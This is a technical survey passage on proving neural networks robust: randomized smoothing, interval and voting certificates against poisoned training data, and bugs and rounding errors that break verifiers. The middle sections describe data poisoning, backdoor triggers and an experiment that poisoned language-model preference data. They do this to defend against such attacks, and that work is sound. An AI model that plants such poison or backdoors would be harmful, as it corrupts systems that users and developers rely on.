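Randomized smoothing places no conditions on the network. It adds Gaussian noise to an image by adding a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The network, called the base classifier, usually trains on noisy images. To classify a new image, the program makes many noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. With σ = 0.5, the noise is far larger than the changes to the image that it protects against.

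Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. On a bell curve, 90 per cent of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

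The worst case in the proof is the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the image moves. With two classes, its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the surface must be 1.28σ = 0.64 away from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards the surface cuts the winning share to 75 per cent, and moving it 0.64 cuts the share to half. Any other base classifier with the same initial 90 per cent keeps at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also show that the vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius.

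Smoothing can be seen as another way to limit sensitivity, with the limit coming from the added noise rather than from orthogonal layers in the network. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any base classifier, applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function whose values at two images differ by at most 1/σ times the distance between the images.

### How sure, and at what price

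Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then set pB to 1 minus that bound. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. For each image, the chance of issuing an invalid certificate is at most 0.1 per cent.

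The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound on pA stays just below 1, and the largest radius is about 3.8σ, compared with about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies. Small radii need little noise, which leaves the image easy to recognise, but σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, which gave 12 per cent certified accuracy and lowered standard accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent.

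Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 noisy copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds. The program abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that the true winner stays the same within the radius, but a vote over few copies may no longer identify it.

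### Removing the noise first

Training a large network on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and a network trained on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) solves both problems by putting an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the program picks the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, cleans the noisy copy and then classifies it. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including this combination, so the certificate remains valid.

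This table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The smoothing results in the last two rows are as listed in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

| Method | Euclidean radius 1 | Euclidean radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 22.4% | not reported |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 45.0% | 28.0% |
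| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 54.3% | 29.5% |

Smoothing with a diffusion model certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at a radius of 1. But the smoothing figures are less precise, because certification is so slow that researchers test only a sample of images. Cohen and colleagues used 500, which leaves a standard error of about two percentage points, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250. The diffusion model raised the time per image from 3 to nearly 26 minutes, so certifying 1,000 images would take 18 days.

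*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this computation by using a single network that classifies the noisy copy directly. The network first learns to produce similar internal values for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then learns the classes. On ImageNet, the paper reports certified accuracy 5.3 per cent higher on average than with the 2022 method, using about 1/85 of the computation.

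In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. Because σ must stay constant within the certified region, they choose it with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities are added. The method takes about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing, and on ImageNet it improved on earlier results by 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

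*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is almost ten times faster. But the calculation relies on a linear approximation of the network near the image, so its radii seem less trustworthy than those from an actual vote.

### Compared with interval-based training

| | Interval-based training | 1-Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
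|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | certain | certain | 99.9% confidence per image |
| Training | about 3 to 10 times an ordinary step | close to ordinary training in the newest designs | on noisy images, or none with existing models |
| Certifying an image | up to minutes with a complete verifier | one pass | about 100,000 passes |
| Networks | usually seven layers | up to two billion parameters, no standard attention | any |
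| ImageNet | about 14% at 1/255 per pixel, images of 64 by 64 | 22% at Euclidean radius 1 | 54% at Euclidean radius 1 |

A 1-Lipschitz network is the only one of the three that can provide a certificate with every prediction for almost no extra computation. Another practical drawback of smoothing is that its certificate covers the vote and not the base classifier, so anyone who wants the protection has to run the vote on every image.

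Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the use, but reducing it seems to take few extra copies. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628.

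Accuracy is harder to compare because the certificates use different measures of distance, but a large enough Euclidean certificate also covers a per-pixel region. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel region of radius 2/255 fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 111/255. The best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, and so slightly less at 111/255, while interval-based training reaches about 65 per cent at a per-pixel radius of 2/255 without artificial images. Interval-based training is therefore the better choice at this radius for someone who cares only about per-pixel changes.

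On ImageNet, the same conversion favours smoothing. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, a change of up to 1/255 per pixel fits inside a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Smoothing with a diffusion model certifies 29.5 per cent of images at a radius of 2, about twice what interval-based training achieves at 1/255 on the reduced images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also notes that converted smoothing certificates can match the best per-pixel results. The conversion works only for small per-pixel radii. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that the largest per-pixel radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74, more than four times the largest in the LipNeXt table.

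## Proving limits on what poisoned training data can do

The certificates described so far apply to a network that has already been trained, and they cover changes to the image it classifies. An attacker can also plant altered examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Modern datasets are too large for anyone to check in full, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which poisoning 1 per cent of the data was enough to cause misclassifications of the attacker's choosing. A certificate against poisoning has to cover every network that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

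Their method, AGT for short, needs a definition of what may happen to the data. It supports three:

- Bounded changes: an attacker may alter up to n examples, with one limit on how far each input value can move and another for the label.
- Replacement: an attacker may swap up to n examples for anything at all.
- Removal: up to n examples disappear.

AGT assumes that the altered run has the same starting weights, example order and settings as the original run, so a certificate covers a single random seed.

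### An interval for every parameter

For each parameter, AGT keeps an interval containing every value that the permitted changes to the training data could produce, and it updates the interval at each training step. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0.5. Each step averages ten gradients, one per example, and subtracts 0.1 times the average from θ. The program clips every gradient to [−1, 1], since otherwise one extreme example could move θ by any amount. The attacker may replace one example. This changes one gradient by at most 2 and the average by at most 0.2, so the attack can shift θ by at most 0.02 in the first step.

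Using the actual gradients gives a slightly tighter bound. Suppose they are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. Their average is 0.1, so clean training moves θ to 0.49. For the highest possible average, AGT drops −0.8 and adds 1, which gives 0.28. For the lowest, it drops 0.9 and adds −1, which gives −0.09. So after one step, θ lies in [0.472, 0.509].

The second step is harder because the nine untouched gradients now depend on an uncertain θ. Suppose each example has a target value and its gradient is θ minus that target. If the attack has pushed θ up, these gradients are larger and push θ back down, so real training partly undoes the damage. As with x − x, interval arithmetic does not track this dependence, so it combines the highest θ with gradients computed from the lowest θ, although the two cannot occur together.

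| Steps on the same ten examples | AGT's interval for θ | Values an attack can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.472, 0.509] | [0.472, 0.509] |
| 2 | [0.443, 0.521] | [0.447, 0.517] |
| 9 | [0.199, 0.680] | [0.322, 0.557] |

No attack of this kind can push θ below 0.18 or above 0.6, however long training lasts. But AGT's interval keeps growing, because the update rule can never narrow it.

In a real network, AGT also has to multiply uncertain weights by uncertain neuron values, first forwards through the layers and then backwards to get the gradients. It picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, although an attacker has to pick the same ones for all of them. It also allows n changes in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues measured the combined effect on a ten-parameter model with 128 training points and one flipped label. After 14 steps, AGT's ten intervals had a total width of 339.7.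 An exact optimiser reduced the total to 15.3, but it took 54 minutes, while AGT took two seconds.

### From parameters to predictions

After the last training step, AGT passes the parameter intervals through the network together with the input. Suppose the small model answers "yes" when θx is above 1, and training stopped after two steps. For x = 3, θx lies in [1.33, 1.56], so the answer is "yes" whatever the attacker did. For x = 2, θx lies in [0.89, 1.04], which includes values on both sides of 1, so AGT can't certify the answer. With several classes, certification requires the predicted class's score interval to lie above all the others.

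Such a prediction is certified stable. If it is also correct, it counts towards certified accuracy, which here means accuracy guaranteed under changes to the training data. Some attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. To cover these attacks, AGT must also put an interval around the input.

### Removed data and privacy

When examples can only be removed, AGT drops the n smallest or the n largest gradients and averages the rest. In the example with one removal, θ lies in [0.480, 0.499] after the first step, an interval about half as wide as the one for a replacement. Clipping is unnecessary because no new examples are added.

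This matters for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model, for instance after someone invokes the European right to be forgotten. SISA, a well-known method, trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those that used the deleted examples. AGT can instead prove that an answer would stay the same if the model were retrained without any n of its training examples. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the operator could then keep the model online while the number of deletion requests stays below n. The operator would need a certificate for every query, and the parameters would still carry traces of the deleted data.

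Certified unlearning usually means a statistical guarantee that the altered model is hard to tell apart from one retrained without the removed data. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), methods for deep networks typically achieve this by fine-tuning with added noise. Many of these methods need a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, which is rarely available for modern networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need this limit.

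AGT also supports differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data leave the probability of any output almost the same. A common approach adds noise to each answer in proportion to the largest change that one person's data could cause, which is 1 for a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0. If AGT proves that replacing any n people's data would leave an answer unchanged, the program can use e^(−βn) in place of 1, where β is at most a sixth of the privacy budget (a smaller budget means stricter privacy). With a budget of 2, the largest allowed β and n = 10, this is 0.036. The noise scale falls by a smaller factor, from 0.5 to 0.11, because the noise must come from a different distribution. In three tests, including one on 40,000 film reviews, accuracy stayed near the noise-free level at budgets up to ten times smaller than the common approach needed.

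### How large the certified models are

| Task | Training data | What AGT analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 records | networks with, for example, one hidden layer of 50 neurons |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 images | a linear model on 32 features |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 images | the final dense layer of a small image network |
| Steering angles for a car | 31,573 images | the dense layers of a small image network |

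For electricity use, the error bounds remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every record.

The retinal network learned to tell normal scans from abnormal ones without seeing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. Sosnin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. Fine-tuning provably made the network more accurate if fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong. That is 20 per cent of the drusen scans in a batch. But if an attacker could put all the wrong labels into one batch, the guarantee would cover only about 600 in total, or about 8 per cent of all 7,754 drusen scans. Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, certified accuracy fell below 50 per cent when the trigger could change each pixel by 0.009.

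These results are far from the scale of a large language model, which has billions of parameters and trains for many thousands of steps. The digit model trained for three steps, each on all 60,000 images. Extra width or depth generally weakened the guarantees, and useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, say that such bounds become vacuous within a few training steps, especially with many classes.

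Exact analysis does not scale either. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack, the training run and the test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. Its models have a single linear layer and are trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when at most five labels were flipped. Interval analysis certified nothing on these datasets.

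### Separate models and a vote

An older method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote, even if the attacker gains complete control of that part's model. The method therefore doesn't need to analyse the training algorithm.

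Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11. If an attacker changes 14 votes, the original winner still leads 26 to 25, but changing one more makes the other class win 26 to 25. The prediction is therefore safe against 14 additions or deletions.

The vote is safe against only seven arbitrary alterations. An example's content determines its part, so that adding one example does not move the others. But an altered example may land in a different part, which puts two votes at risk. If the attacker can change only labels, the program can assign images to parts without using the labels, and the same vote is safe against 14 label flips. Each model can then also learn from all the images, using labels only for its own part.

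The table shows what this costs in accuracy. The certified numbers are the changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

| Images and number of models | Accuracy, any change | Certified additions or deletions | Accuracy, labels only | Certified label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
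| CIFAR-10, 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 89.02% | 392 |

When CIFAR-10 is split among 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 images and is right only 23 per cent of the time. Even with 50 models, their vote is about 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, and it protects against only nine changes in a dataset of 50,000 images. If only the labels could have been tampered with, voting reduces accuracy only slightly.

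For flipped labels on MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues found that the vote gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every case they tested. They put the vote's training time at about 20 hours for 3,000 models, compared with seconds for AGT. Levine and Feizi's own timings imply about eight hours, plus the time to learn the shared features. The models can also train in parallel.

### Fewer voters, and language models

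*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by training several models on each example. Such gains may be limited, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when each model learns from as little data as possible. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to networks of linked items, where one change may affect several parts.

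The basic certificate assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label flips each vote can withstand. If there are only two classes and every model on the winning side needs three flips, overturning the 40 to 11 vote means changing 15 votes, which takes 45 flips, so 44 are safe. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips certified as safe was 219 with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same type.

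That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since Levine and Feizi had certified 392 flips with 1,000 models of another type. The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. Still, it suggests that so many models may be unnecessary. A single model kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, while a vote among 1,000 models can certify at most 500 under the basic rule. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined the two approaches by using AGT-style bounds inside each voting model.

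Ghitu and Wicker (2026) also applied voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. The copies' vote was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to add or delete at least 249 examples to change which tool was chosen. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

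Voting seems to protect against real attacks much larger than those it can certify against. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded up to 49 per cent of the time against a single model and at most 6 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models, even though a vote of that size can certify protection against no more than about ten changes to the data.

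The certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its original training data could sway every vote at once.

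## What a robustness certificate leaves uncovered

A valid certificate can fail to protect the people who rely on it, because the certified property may not match the danger they face. The proof may also contain an error, or the running program may compute something slightly different from the network in the proof.

### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The model's answer to the original input may already be wrong.

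A certificate can be valid even when the network's answer is wrong. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and the network now answers "dog", the program might certify that answer to a radius of 0.3. No further change smaller than 0.3 would alter the answer, but the certificate doesn't reveal the attack. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class with probability 0.75. With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5, every image would get a certificate of radius 0.34. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the correct label of each test image, but someone with a new image doesn't know its label.

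The argument depends on how much the attacker can change the photograph. If the attacker could change the cat photograph by at most 0.3, the original would lie within 0.3 of the altered version, and the certificate would guarantee that both get the same answer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the certified radius therefore cannot have changed the answer. In real use, attackers don't have to stay within that radius.

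Attackers can also choose a different kind of change, such as shifting the image. Moving a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn every black pixel white, which exceeds any useful per-pixel radius, although a person would hardly notice. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, so only trusted users should see the certificates. They also worry, more broadly, that companies will treat a certificate as complete protection and neglect other measures. They want researchers to build shared, audited code, as the OpenDP project has done for differential privacy.

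*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) is the best reply to Cullen and colleagues, though it predates their paper by two years. It argues that resistance to small pixel changes is a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical, and that certificates end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. Most of what Cullen and colleagues say is compatible with these claims, since a minimum requirement need not be sufficient. They accept that partial protection has value but expect users to overestimate it. They support this prediction mainly with an analogy to differential privacy and give no cases of users misled by a certificate, so their criticism of how researchers describe certificates is stronger than their prediction of harm.

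Although each certificate is a proof, certified accuracy is measured on particular test images and only estimates the share of future images that will get a certificate. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified accuracy varies between training runs by more than most published improvements, and that a run with above-average results may lose its lead on a second test set.

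### When the requirement is physical

A pixel radius is a rough substitute for "changes that should not matter". Some requirements are easier to state exactly because they concern physical quantities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes an annual competition for verifiers that includes problems from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft as input and recommend a turn or no action. One requirement is that they must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement covers a range of real situations instead of a small region around one photograph.

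Even this proof covers only a single recommendation. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on how they move and on every later recommendation. For a controller that must keep a machine stable, engineers can prove stability over the whole sequence of steps with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For example, if each step multiplies the deviation x by 0.8, V = x² works because each step reduces it to 64 per cent of its previous value.

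Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train two small networks to keep a pendulum upright. One chooses the motor's torque from the angle and speed, and the other computes V. In their best design, called PLNet, the structure of the second network guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so only the fall in V needs a proof:

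1. The program divides a square of possible states into rectangular cells.
2. In each cell, α,β-CROWN encloses the equations of motion between linear expressions, and interval arithmetic bounds the values of the neurons.
3. A solver computes an upper limit on the change in V. If the limit is negative in every cell, V falls throughout the square.
4. The program finds the lowest value of V in a band just outside the square. A pendulum that starts inside the square with a lower V can never leave, because V would have to rise.

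The square covered angles and speeds from −12 to 12 (in radians and radians per second), an area of 576. The region certified in step 4 had an average area of 132, and checking further rings around the square without retraining enlarged it to 821. With a plain quadratic V, the area was 60 before enlargement and 324 after. All five PLNet runs succeeded and took a little over four minutes each, including training. In a second test, on a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic V had the larger area after enlargement, 56 compared with 24 for PLNet.

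The pendulum is an easy case because its motor can exert 6 newton-metres of torque, about eight times the most that gravity can exert on it, and its state has only two variables. The proof leaves out a small area around the upright position, where V changes too little for the solver to handle, so it can show that the pendulum stays close to upright but not that it settles there exactly. The proof also assumes that time passes in steps of 0.05 seconds and that the equations of motion are exactly right, so it does not cover a pendulum with more friction than the equations allow for.

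*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies certified training to the same kind of requirement, and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) treats systems that change continuously.

### False proofs

A verifier's code can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is correct. These bugs are hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute the proofs it claims. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set on vision transformers, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an external solver.

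Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), who recount this case in *SoundnessBench*, built test problems with known answers. For each problem, they choose a point near the edge of the permitted region and train a network to misclassify it by a narrow margin, so any verifier that claims to prove the network robust in that region must be wrong. They also use adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else. They keep the problem only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, fail to find a counterexample.

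The final set has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In one of their two modes, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly claimed to have proved 10 of the 20 problems on networks with average pooling. Both relied on the same library, which gave wrong bounds without a warning unless each averaged block started where the previous one ended. Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak evidence that their proofs were correct. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

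The 2023 version of the verifier Marabou wrongly reported proofs for all ten problems on one network and for 19 of the 20 problems on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver but have not found the exact cause.

Verifiers still make errors. In the 2026 competition, tools lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track and gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. These counts include counterexamples that a tool announced but did not properly supply, so not all of them are false proofs. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some may have gone unnoticed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded" (an AI wrote it from its developers'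 instructions) and solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

### Letting a small program check the proof

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists has to cover every case. Some verifiers therefore record the steps of the proof so that a much smaller program can check them, and users then need to trust only that program.

The small network from the discussion of branch and bound, with margin 0.5 + 2 × ReLU(x) − x, shows what such a record contains. The verifier splits the problem at x = 0 and shows in each case that a margin of zero or less is impossible:

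- For x ≥ 0, the margin is 0.5 + x. Adding the inequalities 0.5 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, a contradiction.
- For x ≤ 0, the margin is 0.5 − x. Adding 0.5 − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0 again.

The record lists the split and the number by which to multiply each inequality before adding, here always 1. Finding the right multipliers for a large network is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker never rounds. It also shows that with d variables, d + 1 inequalities are always enough to reach such a contradiction, which matches the two inequalities used in the one-variable example.

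The proof record for a large network can be very long because it has to cover every case. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a method that always produced short proofs would show that NP and coNP, two classes of problems in complexity theory, are equal, which most theorists doubt.

The checker must also be correct. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so users had reason to doubt it too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a language that also let them prove the mathematics behind the checks. *TorchLean* (2026) does similar work in Lean, checking the bounds that outside verifiers supply instead of trusting them. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs eventually, but it does not yet.

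### Rounding and the order of addition

Even a fully checked proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Numbers of this size are 2 apart in the format, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶.

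Each neuron in a network may add thousands of products. A graphics processor adds them in parallel groups, and the grouping can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed at once. The 32-bit format that most networks use rounds more coarsely than double precision, and 16-bit formats round more coarsely still. If a proof guarantees a margin of only 0.0000001, rounding can make the actual margin negative.

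Rounding can even invalidate properties that the proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases, so interval analysis computes only its values at the two ends of an interval. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.000003.

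Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that this matters in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They efficiently found cases in which two verifiers' proofs did not hold for the networks as actually computed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program might produce. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally under one precision or order of operations and misclassify almost everything under another. In some tests, changing only the number of images processed at once cut accuracy from 98 to 0.1 per cent. None of the ten verifier configurations tested detected all of these networks.

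Those networks were designed to cause failures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined three ordinary networks, using a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. An attack found no false certificates for the test images at the usual radii. False certificates did exist at radii of about a millionth or less, but those are far too small to matter. When Murray deliberately altered the networks' weights, however, the attack refuted 24 certificates on MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent of those issued) at the usual radii, although accuracy had dropped by less than two points. Rounding therefore seems a minor danger for people who trained the network themselves, but a more serious one if they downloaded it from a source they don't know.

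Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one verifier could prove a property and another refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software.

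### What the remedies cost

Outward rounding protects the proof from the verifier's rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. But computing (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 this way gives the interval [1, 1], which excludes the 0 a program would get by adding in the other order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules.

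Outward rounding can also make the bounds useless. The table gives certified accuracy from Murray's tests, including tests of GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly has a mode that accounts for 32-bit rounding.

| Images | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, 32-bit | Murray, exact network | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
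| Fashion-MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Murray's method builds on a certifier for exact arithmetic, which requires the margin to exceed the network's sensitivity limit times the radius. Murray adds an allowance to this product for the most that rounding could change the margin anywhere within the radius. If the margin is 0.60 and the product is 0.55, the certificate holds with an allowance of 0.02 but not with one of 0.08. Raising the sensitivity limit instead would not account for rounding, which can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, as SoftSign shows.

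The allowance is large for CIFAR-10 because it grows with the size of the whole input, and a colour image has 3,072 values. Replacing some worst-case figures with measurements from a 64-bit run recovers more than half of the loss. Each network first needs a calculation that takes seconds to minutes, after which certifying an image takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The extra protection removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. The relative error of a 16-bit sum can grow by 2⁻¹¹ per term, or 150 per cent over 3,072 terms.

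Standard error bounds for long sums hold for any order of addition, so Murray's approach should also cover reordered sums, though the tests used only one way of running the networks. The approach applies to fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU. Murray's theory has a computer-checked proof, but the certifier that produced these figures is a separate Python program with no such proof.

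A more direct remedy is to verify the C code that will run, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers were right on average 11 per cent of the time, wrong 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise reached no verdict. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 nonexistent bugs. ESBMC, which all the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Another tool, PeSCo, reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. The average success rate was highest for single layers, but was still only 42 per cent.

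Engineers can instead make the program predictable by fixing the order of every operation. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries that give identical results on every run take considerable engineering work and reduce speed. The fixed order also has to match the one in the verifier, so changing the library or hardware would require a new proof.

Static analysis of the implementation is cheaper but covers less, since neither PHOENIX nor KernelArmor can show that a routine computes the right numbers.
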